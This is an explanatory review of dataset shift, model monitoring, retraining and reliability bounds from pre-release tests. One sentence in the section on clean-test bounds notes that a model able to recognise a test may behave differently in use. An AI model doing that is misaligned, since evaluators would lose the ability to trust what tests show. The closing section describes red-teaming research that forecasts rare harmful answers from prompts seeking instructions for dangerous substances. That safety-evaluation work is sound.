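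Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million for the third quarter, because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet finished buying. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported a third-quarter loss of more than $380 million, but that figure is for the whole operation.

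According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down averages about $31,000 per home bought. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that the company wanted $2.8 billion for 7,000 homes, or $400,000 each, so it had overpaid by very roughly 8%. An error of that size matters little to someone looking up the value of a neighbour's house, but it led to heavy losses for a company that bought thousands of homes based on its forecasts.

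The record only partly supports the common view that Zillow's model failed because the housing market changed. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that home prices had been far more unpredictable than the company anticipated. Prices may have become harder to forecast during the pandemic, which would be a shift, or they may always have been this hard to forecast and Zillow was overconfident from the start. Distinguishing these explanations would require the size of the model's errors both before and during 2021, which neither the company's statement nor the press reports give.

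Another explanation is operational delay. When Zillow stopped signing new contracts in October, it blamed a backlog of renovations and a lack of operational capacity. In its third-quarter results, the company added that limited resale capacity had pushed some sales into the fourth quarter. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found it too hard to forecast prices more than six months ahead. Delays would have made its forecasts less accurate even if the market had behaved as it always had. If prices move like a random walk, the typical forecast error grows with the square root of time, so it is about 1.4 times as large for a home that takes six months to sell as for one that takes three.

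Another possible cause is that owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high, which would have affected purchases from the first day. Suppose that half the offers were 5% too high and half 5% too low, and that owners accepted 60% of the high ones and 20% of the low ones. Three-quarters of the homes bought would then be overpriced, and the company would overpay by 2.5% on average, even though its valuations were right on average across all the homes it valued. Testing the model on all recent sales would not reveal this.

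A change in the market probably contributed to Zillow's loss. The company wrote the homes down in the same quarter it bought them, so it must have lowered its own estimates within three months. But we can't tell from the public record how much of the loss came from shift, overconfidence, slow renovation or owners' choice of which offers to accept.

### What engineers say about running models

Interviews with engineers cover less spectacular failures. For *We Have No Idea How Models Will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 people who keep models running in fields such as advertising, banking and self-driving cars. They held the interviews, each 45 to 75 minutes long, in the 2021–22 academic year, recruiting first through professional contacts and later through online communities to reach smaller companies.

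Many of the failures these engineers described were faults in the data, and most seemed specific to one system. One engineer noticed that data meant to cover 50 states covered only 40. Another found that half the values in one input had been missing for a long time. Models were often much less accurate immediately after launch than in testing. One cause was training on information that does not yet exist when the model has to make a prediction. As with the hospital data pipelines described earlier, this loss of accuracy did not come from the passage of time.

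The engineers often put an alert on every input and every prediction, and false alarms were a common complaint. One said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Even careful checks produce many false alarms when there are enough of them. If a team checks 200 inputs once a day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 730 false alarms a year. If five real faults also occurred that year, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would matter. Some people respond by silencing alerts and may then miss a real drop in performance. Stricter thresholds would also reduce the number of alerts, but an engineer at a cloud computing company said that nobody knows where to set them. When the person who chose the thresholds leaves, their successor may not understand them.

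These companies typically retrained their models on a schedule. Between retrainings, engineers patched individual mistakes with hand-written rules. One model kept failing to recognize the name of the Egyptian president, which has many spellings. An engineer added a rule for that name because relabelling the training data would have been too much work. As such rules accumulate, they may hide a model's performance decay by making up for its mistakes.

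### How many organizations monitor their models

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed only people whose job included monitoring, so their findings can't show how common monitoring is. Two surveys covered this directly. Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, asked what share of deployed projects have their models monitored. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, asked practitioners whether they monitor their systems at all.

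| | Zimelewicz and colleagues | Naveed, Grundy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 188, in 25 countries | 91, in 11 countries |
| Largest national group | Brazil | Pakistan (35%) |
| Recruitment | Partner companies and social media | 63 through social media and direct messages, 28 through a site that pays participants |
| Result | 33% said less than a fifth of projects, 19% said more than four-fifths | 77% monitor, 23% do not |

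The two results are compatible, because someone who monitors one system in ten would count as a yes in the second survey. The higher figure is not evidence that monitoring spread after the first survey, which ran from January to April 2022. The average monitored share reported in the first survey was about 42%, calculated from the midpoint of each answer range. This is an average of respondents' impressions, and it may count a large company's projects several times.

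The first survey is also far less precise than it appears. Zimelewicz and colleagues give the 33% a 95% confidence interval less than half a percentage point wide, but with 160 answers to the question, the interval should run from about 26% to 40%. Theirs is about 30 times too narrow, an error that would result from treating their 1,000 simulated samples as independent data. Even the wider interval assumes a random sample, and they used a convenience sample.

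In the first survey, 63% of respondents said they tracked a model's inputs and outputs, but without correct answers to compare against, such records can't show whether the model is still right. In the second survey, 38% of the problems practitioners described concerned the quality of a model's output. That category includes shift, but also badly formatted data and false statements by language models, so the share due to shift is unknown.

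About three-quarters of the practitioners who monitored their systems had run into problems in use, compared with about half of those who did not monitor. People who monitor notice more problems, and people who have had problems are more likely to start monitoring. The number of failures people report depends on how hard they look, so a team that reports none may not have looked. About 40% of respondents took three days or more to find and fix a problem.

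Organizations that want to monitor their models have many tools to choose from but little evidence of how well those tools work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 of them academic and the rest material such as product documentation. Of the 78 that presented a tool or method, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and 9 tested it on a live system. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic research and included many claims by vendors about their own products.

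### NIST AI 800-4

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) consulted a larger group for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report, published in March 2026, is mainly about generative AI and draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the third had 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. (These add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250.) Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from the organizers' notes. The team also reviewed 87 papers, which it found by following citations from a few starting papers, by searching and by asking participants. Two reviewers then sorted the statements by theme.

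The report lists detecting performance degradation and drift as a barrier to monitoring. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, puts it first among the barriers that affect particular kinds of monitoring. The report's direct support for it is one cited paper and two questions from participants. One participant asked how to detect that a model has become stale. The other asked what happens to drift monitoring when people act quickly on its results, the difficulty hospitals face when doctors treat the patients a model flags. The questions show that practitioners lack an agreed method, but not how many systems degrade.

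Rao and colleagues give more detail on why degradation is hard to detect. Besides late or missing labels, they mention the cost of labelling and declines that appear only after long tracking, which requires extra record-keeping. One participant asked whether anyone had established a baseline for performance, without which a decline can't be measured. Participants also mentioned the cost of monitoring and the shortage of qualified staff.

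Participants said that companies also lack incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. One said that current efforts focus on incidents and depend heavily on news coverage.

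## Experiments on detecting shift and repairing models

Because correct labels often arrive late, researchers have tried to detect harmful shift from inputs alone. In experiments, they can create a shift or replay one from stored records, then use held-back labels to check whether an alarm was right and whether a repair worked.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two sets of inputs would be if both came from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on small images of digits and objects. The version that did best overall has four steps:

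1. Take a sample of old inputs that the model did not train on and a sample of new ones.
2. Run the model on both and keep its outputs. A model with ten possible answers turns each image into ten probabilities.
3. For each of the ten, find the largest gap Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|, where F(z) is the share of a sample with a value of at most z. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives the probability, or p-value, of so large a gap arising by chance.
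4. Raise an alarm if the smallest of the ten p-values is below 0.05/10 = 0.005. Dividing by ten keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

With 100 inputs in each sample, the gap must reach about 24 percentage points for the test to detect a shift, compared with 2.4 points with 10,000 inputs in each. Accordingly, the test detected a larger share of the simulated shifts as the samples grew.

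| Simulated shift | 100 new inputs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, such as heavy noise | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| One class becomes rarer or disappears | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The last row is a form of label shift and is also counted among the small shifts. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were hard to detect too, with a detection rate of 25% at 100 inputs.

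### Alarms without harm

A p-value measures the evidence for a difference, not its size or its effect on the model. *Failing Loudly* trained a classifier on images of 100 objects from half of the viewing angles, then gave it images from the other half. The statistical test clearly detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The test even detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in one lean slightly more than in the other. With enough data, such a test will flag almost any change, including many that do not matter.

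Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, changed a network's internal features without changing its outputs. The last layer computes the outputs as Wh + b, where h is the list of features and W and b are fixed, so adding any δ for which Wδ = 0 to h leaves every output the same. In the two public chest X-ray classifiers they studied, h has 1,024 numbers, and δ can lie along 1,013 independent directions. They moved the features along such a direction in six trials. An alarm that monitored the features went off every time, and one that monitored five of the outputs never did.

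They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, for instance by blurring or rotating them. The alarm on features went off in 97% of these trials and the alarm on outputs in 52%. Neither rate measures how often the model got worse, and its calibration improved in 22 of the 60 trials.

The size of a change in the outputs helped predict only some measures of harm. One was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The average movement of the predicted probabilities predicted the rise in this score with less than half the error of a guess based on the other kinds of alteration. For the loss of AUROC, the same signal had 63% more error than the guess, and a signal based on the features did best. A hospital would therefore have to decide which measure of harm it cares about before choosing what to monitor.

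These rankings may not carry over to good models or natural shifts. Badea and colleagues used both classifiers even though their AUROCs were below the 0.75 minimum they had set in advance. The separation between alarms and harm is better supported, because it follows from the algebra and reappeared in two other models with AUROCs above 0.75.

An alarm and a loss of accuracy can each occur without the other. The two worlds in the theory section, which differed only in their correct answers, are an example of a loss without an alarm.

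### Chest X-rays during the first COVID-19 wave

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested such alarms on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Their model checked the X-rays for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They repeatedly compared 500 recent X-rays with 500 from an earlier period, using both the images and the model's outputs. The alarm went off, after a delay, when COVID-19 arrived and again when the first wave ended, but the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

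Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. Their result is less helpful to a hospital that wants to know whether its model still works, because the drift alarm came without any measured loss in performance. But the AUROC may have missed a loss. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so failing to recognize it did not lower the model's score. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, which the pandemic may also have changed. Averaging over the 14 findings also hides changes in single findings, which were larger than the change in the average when Kore and colleagues altered the mix of patients.

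Those simulated changes show how many images a detector needs. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected the change when an extra 5% of the new images came from patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed an extra 30% for patients over 65 and 40% for men. For men, that would mean a rise from half of all patients to 70%. With 500 images, it never detected the extra men. A small provider may need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

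Testing more often does not solve this, because each test brings another chance of a false alarm. Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing. Even if nothing changed, independent monthly tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in almost half of all years.

A drift alarm can still be useful to people who have labels. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women every month, to match its mix of patients, and finds that 7 of the men's alerts and 2 of the women's are false. If women then became nine in ten of its patients, about 19% of all alerts would be false, but the monthly sample would still show 9%. (The article prints slightly different percentages; these are calculated from its counts.) With an alarm for the changed mix of patients, the hospital would know to draw a new sample.

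### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled inputs. The simplest uses the model's average confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer, as the estimate. This works if the model is calibrated on the new data, but networks are often overconfident there.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose a different use of confidence, called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model gets 10% of its old test cases wrong. The developer finds the confidence level that 10% of all the old test cases fall below. If 18% of new inputs fall below the same level, the estimated error rate on the new inputs is 18%.

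The method assumes that there are as many right answers below the confidence threshold as wrong answers above it, so the two cancel. The choice of threshold guarantees this only on the old data. In the following illustration, each column describes 1,000 cases.

| | Old data | New data, assumption holds | New data, assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure and wrong | 60 | 110 | 110 |
| Unsure and right | 40 | 70 | 70 |
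| Confident and wrong | 40 | 70 | 150 |
| Confident and right | 860 | 750 | 670 |
| Estimated error | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| True error | 10% | 18% | 26% |

The last two columns look identical to someone without labels, because 180 answers are unsure in both.

In experiments with the image and text models of the time, the assumption often held well enough. After a standard recalibration on the old data, the estimate was off by an average of 0.8 points on rebuilt and redrawn versions of ImageNet, 1.6 on the Amazon reviews from WILDS and 2.7 on its satellite images. Using the same models' average confidence as the estimate gave errors of 6.0, 2.4 and 12.8 points. It is harder to say how useful the estimate is, because the main comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to assume that accuracy has not changed. On the Amazon reviews, where shift does little harm, that assumption might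 have been nearly as good.

The method did much worse when the new pictures showed kinds of animal or object that were absent from training but belonged to familiar categories. Its average error on four such datasets ranged from 7 to 18 points. A network can be as confident about an unfamiliar breed of dog as about one it has learned, so it makes confident mistakes in the cases where a developer most needs a warning.

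Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. The medical test from the first section shows why. Its alarm rate drops from 26% in the clinic to 11.6% in screening, and either label shift or covariate shift could produce that drop. Under label shift, accuracy is still 90%. Under covariate shift, where an alarm still means a 69% chance of disease, accuracy has risen to 94%.

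### Changed customers or broken records

Another possibility is that the population has not changed and the records are wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening may drop because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also drop because the software failed to match customers to their listening history and entered zeros for people who listen as much as before.

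The experiment compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score. Importance weighting assumes that the mix of customers has changed. Optimal transport matches new records to similar old ones and uses the old records' labels, which assumes that only the way the data is recorded has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What really happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
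|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records were set to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was true. Otherwise it did worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on old data with known labels. If customers' ages are missing from 60% of new records, they delete the age from 60% of the old records and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then weight the old records to match today's customers, using only columns unaffected by the fault, and evaluate the model. With missing data, their estimate of the streaming model's accuracy was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. On the 12 tasks from TableShift, the errors were 1.7, 2.6 and 3.4 points, respectively. However,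 assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score of a model of loan defaults.

These results are a best case, because the researchers created the faults and gave the method a correct list of them. Even so, the method missed the worst week of a 12-week simulation, week 8, when the model's performance fell sharply and the share of customers leaving almost doubled. The cause is unknown, but customers with the same records may have become more likely to leave, which is concept shift. The labels needed to reveal such a shift took 37 days to arrive.

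The simulation also showed that the most obvious fault is not always worth fixing first. In week 6, a failed match affected a large share of records, but repairing it would have helped little. In week 12, replacing outdated listening data with fresh data would have lowered the F1 score.

### Recalibrating and retraining

The mildest repair for a model that has got worse is recalibration, which fits a curve that converts the model's probabilities into the rates observed in recent cases. It leaves the order of the cases almost unchanged, so it suits models like those for kidney injury, which continued to rank patients well but overstated their risk. Recalibration needs few labels if the curve is simple. For example, about 475 recent cases are enough to estimate a rate near 5% with a standard error of one percentage point.

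Refitting, usually called retraining, re-estimates all the model's parameters from recent labelled cases, with the same inputs and settings. It can also restore the ranking, but it needs far more labels, and the developer has to validate what is in effect a new model.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared these repairs on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and used it to predict defaults on loans from each year between 2010 and 2018. One policy updated the model only after an alarm. Larger changes in the inputs triggered the alarm on their own, while milder changes triggered it only if the model was also poorly calibrated, as measured by the average gap between predicted and observed default rates.

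| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Cost units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0 |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 9 |
| Retraining every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 45 |
| Updates after an alarm (one retraining, two recalibrations) | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 12 |

Yearly retraining improved AUROC the most, and a single retraining triggered by the alarm achieved about three-fifths of that gain. This does not show that the alarm was useful, because the comparison did not include retraining once on a fixed date, which might have done as well. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the alarm's thresholds using the same nine years of data on which they tested it, an advantage the alarm would not have in deployment.

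They recommend the alarm mainly because AUROC and calibration changed least from year to year under it. However, the confidence intervals for this measure overlap widely, and stability is a doubtful goal because a stable model can be equally bad every year. A version with one fewer recalibration had a lower calibration error (2.6 points), but they rejected it because it was less stable.

The study probably overstates how much a lender could gain from any form of updating. Each year's update uses the outcomes of the previous year's loans, but a loan issued in December has had no time to default by January, so a real lender would have to learn from older loans. Some of the gain from retraining may also come from larger training sets rather than newer data.

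### Learning from bad recent data

Retraining on faulty data can make a model worse. Suppose that 10 in every 100 customers of the streaming service are inactive and have a 60% chance of leaving, while the other 90 are active and have a 5% chance. A fault then records half of the active customers as inactive. Of the 55 customers who now appear inactive, about 8 will leave, or 15%. A model retrained on these records predicts a 15% risk for customers recorded as inactive. That is right on average while the fault lasts, but after the fault is repaired, the model still predicts 15% for inactive customers, whose actual risk is 60%.

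Hospitals face a similar problem when their alarms help prevent patients from deteriorating. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a model retrained on the resulting records would learn that 27% of flagged patients deteriorate, instead of 53%, and might stop flagging patients who need the alarm to stay safe.

Retraining also comes too late for a sudden change, as it did when the Boston hospital replaced its record system. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that hospitals keep track of planned changes and adjust their models beforehand. Someone who knows which new code will replace an old one can translate between them on the day of the switch, without any labels. They point out that some other changes can't be corrected for until enough data from the new conditions have accumulated.

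### Adaptation at test time

Test-time adaptation updates a model as it runs, using unlabelled inputs, without waiting for labels. One common method recomputes the averages that a network uses to rescale its internal features, so that darker photographs, for example, still produce features in the usual range. Another adjusts the network to make its predictions on the new inputs more confident.

Whether rescaling is the right repair depends on what caused the shift. Suppose a model flags patients with a blood value above 60. The average value rises from 50 to 60, so the system subtracts 10 from every reading. This is correct if a new machine reads 10 too high. But if the patients are sicker, the system changes a true value of 65 to 55, and the model fails to flag that patient. The readings can be identical in both cases. Increasing confidence has a similar weakness, because it can raise the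 model's confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

Rahman and Tabassum did not include this kind of repair in their comparison. Each adjustment builds on the last, so an early mistake can grow. A developer can limit this risk by running an unchanged copy of the model alongside the adjusted one and checking both against whatever labels arrive.

### How often to update

Rahman and Tabassum assumed their costs rather than measuring them, charging five units for a retraining and one for a recalibration. At those rates, the updates after an alarm should cost 7 units, but the table lists 12. The other five may be for the initial training, which they did not charge to the policy without updates. Their claim that the alarm saves 73% of the cost of yearly retraining depends on these choices.

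Simple arithmetic gives a better sense of how much the timing matters. Suppose that a retraining costs c, including labels and validation, and that every month of age adds b to the monthly losses from mistakes. If the developer retrains every T months, the average monthly cost is

c/T + bT/2,

which is lowest at T = √(2c/b). With c = $50,000 and b = $1,000, the best interval is 10 months and the cost is $10,000 a month. Retraining twice or half as often raises it by only a quarter. A rough schedule is therefore good enough when decay is gradual, provided that the developer has some idea of how fast it is.

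Models decay at very different speeds. Annual retraining of all the insurance models that Ji and colleagues studied would mostly have been wasted effort in an ordinary year. Many more of the models fell behind in 2020, and a fixed schedule can't account for such a year in advance.

### Which shifts need fresh labels

Faults in the data are the easiest problems to catch in time. On a busy system, counting missing values can reveal an empty column within minutes, and a hundred inputs are usually enough to detect a large change in images. An unfamiliar disease or type of customer may show up within weeks if it is common enough. Smaller changes in the mix of cases can take thousands of inputs to detect, but they often do little damage unless the model performs much worse on the group whose share is growing.

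A few labels are more useful than many unlabelled inputs for judging whether a detected shift has reduced a model's accuracy. For a model that used to be right 90% of the time, about 70 randomly chosen new labels give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall to 85% takes about 250 labels, and a fall to 88% about 1,500. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that look least like the old data. This can show with fewer labels whether the model is accurate on new kinds of input, but accuracy on those inputs does not measure overall accuracy.

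Detecting concept shift always requires fresh labels, including some for inputs that look ordinary. Detection time therefore depends mostly on how long it takes to learn the outcome. A hospital can ask a radiologist to read 250 X-rays this week, but a lender must wait to see who repays, and will meanwhile make many more loans with the same model.

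## What a passed pre-release test proves when inputs change

Developers must decide whether to release a system before they have labels from its use, so they have to rely on tests. When a failure would be dangerous, they usually want the system to handle every test case correctly. Such a result puts an upper bound on the system's likely failure rate, but the bound depends heavily on how far the inputs in use differ from those in the test.

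### The bound for a clean test

Suppose the system fails with probability q on a random case from the test distribution. The chance that it passes n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks as q grows. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which a clean result would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes 3,000 test cases without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least one of the cases more than 95% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, from the first section, gives a looser bound of about 2.2% because it doesn't account for results varying less when failures are rare. A single failure among the 3,000 cases would raise the 0.1% bound to about 4.7/3,000, or 0.16%.

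The nuclear industry uses the same calculation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) extend it, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, to systems whose use differs from their test. They cite the reactor protection system at Sizewell B in England, which engineers put through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail at most once in 1,000. At 99% confidence, the upper bound on the failure probability after n tests without a failure is about 4.6/n, so 5,000 such tests would give 0.00092, just under the claimed limit of 0.001.

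Tests of AI systems often break the conditions for this bound. The bound requires independent cases. If a developer makes 3,000 cases by rewording 100 questions 30 times each, and the system treats all versions of a question alike, the test counts as only 100 cases and the bound is 3%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive bounds that drop this assumption and include the evaluator's doubts about it in the calculation. Someone also has to notice every failure, which is much easier with a reactor shutdown system than with a chatbot that gives medical advice. After a failure, Bishop and Povyakalo expect engineers to correct the software and test it again from scratch. A developer who instead trains a model on the cases it failed and reruns them learns almost nothing about its failure rate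 on other cases. The bound also assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use, but a model that can recognize a test may behave differently.

### Adding the shift

Now let the inputs change while the right response to each one stays the same. Let u be the share of inputs in use that the test could not have contained, and let B be the largest density ratio, Q(x)/P(x), among the rest. Then, with 95% confidence,

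R_Q(f) ≤ B·R_P(f) + u ≤ 3B/n + u.

Each covered input is at most B times as common in use as in the test, so failures on covered inputs are also at most B times as common. The test has no results for the uncovered inputs, so the bound counts them all as failures.

| Inputs in use | Bound after 3,000 clean cases | Clean cases needed to show less than one failure in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | 0.1% | 3 million |
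| Largest density ratio of 20 | 2% | 60 million |
| Ratio of 20, and 1% of inputs untested | 3% | No number is enough |

Suppose that questions about children's medicines make up 1% of the test and 20% of use. Only 30 of the 3,000 test cases are then about children's medicines. A system that gets 10% of such questions wrong still has a 4% chance of passing all 30, so the test barely rules out a 10% failure rate on them. Because these questions make up 20% of use, that rate would mean failures in 2% of all use, which is where the 2% bound comes from. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the bound must cover the case where all the system's failures are on the kind of question that has become more common.

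Under label shift, the same formula holds if B is the largest ratio of an answer's frequency in use to its frequency in the test.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests covering five kinds of emergency, only six of them of the rarest kind. If the emergencies in use occur in the same proportions as in the test, the bound on the failure probability is 0.1%. If the rarest kind rises from 0.2% of emergencies to 10.2%, the density ratio is 51, and the simple formula multiplies the bound by 51 to give 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because the approximation behind 3/n is too pessimistic when there are only six tests.

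It would be wrong to divide 3 by the effective sample size from the theory section instead. In this example the effective sample size is about 500, which would suggest a bound of 0.6%, when the true one is almost seven times higher. Effective sample size describes the average effect of the weights on precision, whereas a bound for a clean test depends on the worst-covered kind of input. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger makes this mistake, as Bishop and Povyakalo point out. (They print its result as 0.2%, but that figure leaves out the factor ln 20.)

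In practice, B is hard to find because developers can usually compare only broad groups of inputs, and a narrower group within one of these may have a larger ratio. For example, medical questions might be twice as common in use as in the test, while questions about one new drug are 100 times as common. Developers of ordinary software can sometimes avoid this problem. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) rescales a bound according to how often each segment of the program's code runs, and in some cases obtains a maximum failure rate for any pattern of use. But a neural network typically runs much the same operations on every input, so a count of executed code reveals little about which inputs the test has covered.

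### When the right response changes

Concept shift breaks the bound even if the inputs do not change. Suppose an airline's chatbot correctly tells customers they can cancel a booking free of charge within 48 hours, and it passes 3,000 test cases. The airline then shortens the period to 24 hours, and customers keep asking the same questions in the same proportions. Every density ratio is 1 and the test covered everything, so the formula still gives 0.1%. If 5% of the questions are about free cancellation, the chatbot now fails on at least 5% of cases, fifty times the bound.

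The derivation fails because it assumed that a response that was right in the test is also right in use. If c is the share of use in which the correct response has changed, the valid bound is 3B/n + u + c. As the example of two worlds with identical data in the theory section showed, c cannot be estimated from the inputs alone. Rerunning the test does not help either, because the answer key still contains the 48-hour rule. Where a question has only one right answer, a chatbot with a perfect record in the old test is certain to fail on the affected inputs, because it reliably gives the answer that used to be correct.

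### Failure rates too low to test

A failure rate bound of 0.1% is good enough for many uses, but it is too weak for a company whose chatbot answers ten million questions a day, because it allows 10,000 failures daily. Engineers of aircraft and other critical systems faced this problem decades ago.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. The figure is less extravagant than it sounds. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it means about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They asked what an evaluator can conclude after a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. If the evaluator starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program survives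 a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So the chance that it will run without failure for as long again is one half. An even chance of surviving the next billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, more than 100,000 years on one machine. An evaluator can reach such confidence with less testing only by already having it before the tests begin. In one of their examples, an evaluator who needs a median time to first failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours beforehand.

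Finding and fixing faults during the test does not solve the problem. The faults that show up often are found first, so those that remain are increasingly rare. In the records of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures, but only 1/70 after 130. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Those rates apply to one pattern of use, and a change in the inputs could make a rare fault cause frequent errors. Littlewood and Strigini warn that no method could carry a reliability estimate over from one environment to another.

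A developer's good record with earlier products is only modest evidence that the next one will meet the requirement. If all n earlier products have met it, and the evaluator again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the probability is 92%, and even that generously assumes that the new product is like the old ones.

Self-driving cars raised the same issue for a much wider public. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as American drivers, whose death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require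 about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. By comparison, Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

Less serious events take fewer miles to test for. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly four million miles without an injury would be enough. But dataset shift makes all these distances longer. If some kind of driving, such as driving on icy roads, were 20 times as common in use as in the test, the 275 million miles needed for deaths would become 5.5 billion.

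### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A clean test records only that each case passed, and some of those passes may have been narrow. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal in testing may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use these measurements to estimate how high this probability will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

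The method has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. It implies that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase from 100 to 1,000 then multiplies −log p by two-thirds, from 6 to 4. Another tenfold increase gives 2.67, or a probability of about 0.2% for the worst prompt in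 10,000, and one more gives 1.78, or about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. An ordinary test of the same 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no failures.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had one model write prompts asking for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using Claude models from 2024, they forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger in 72% of its forecasts. The new method underestimated it in 34%, which is still a lot for a safety check.

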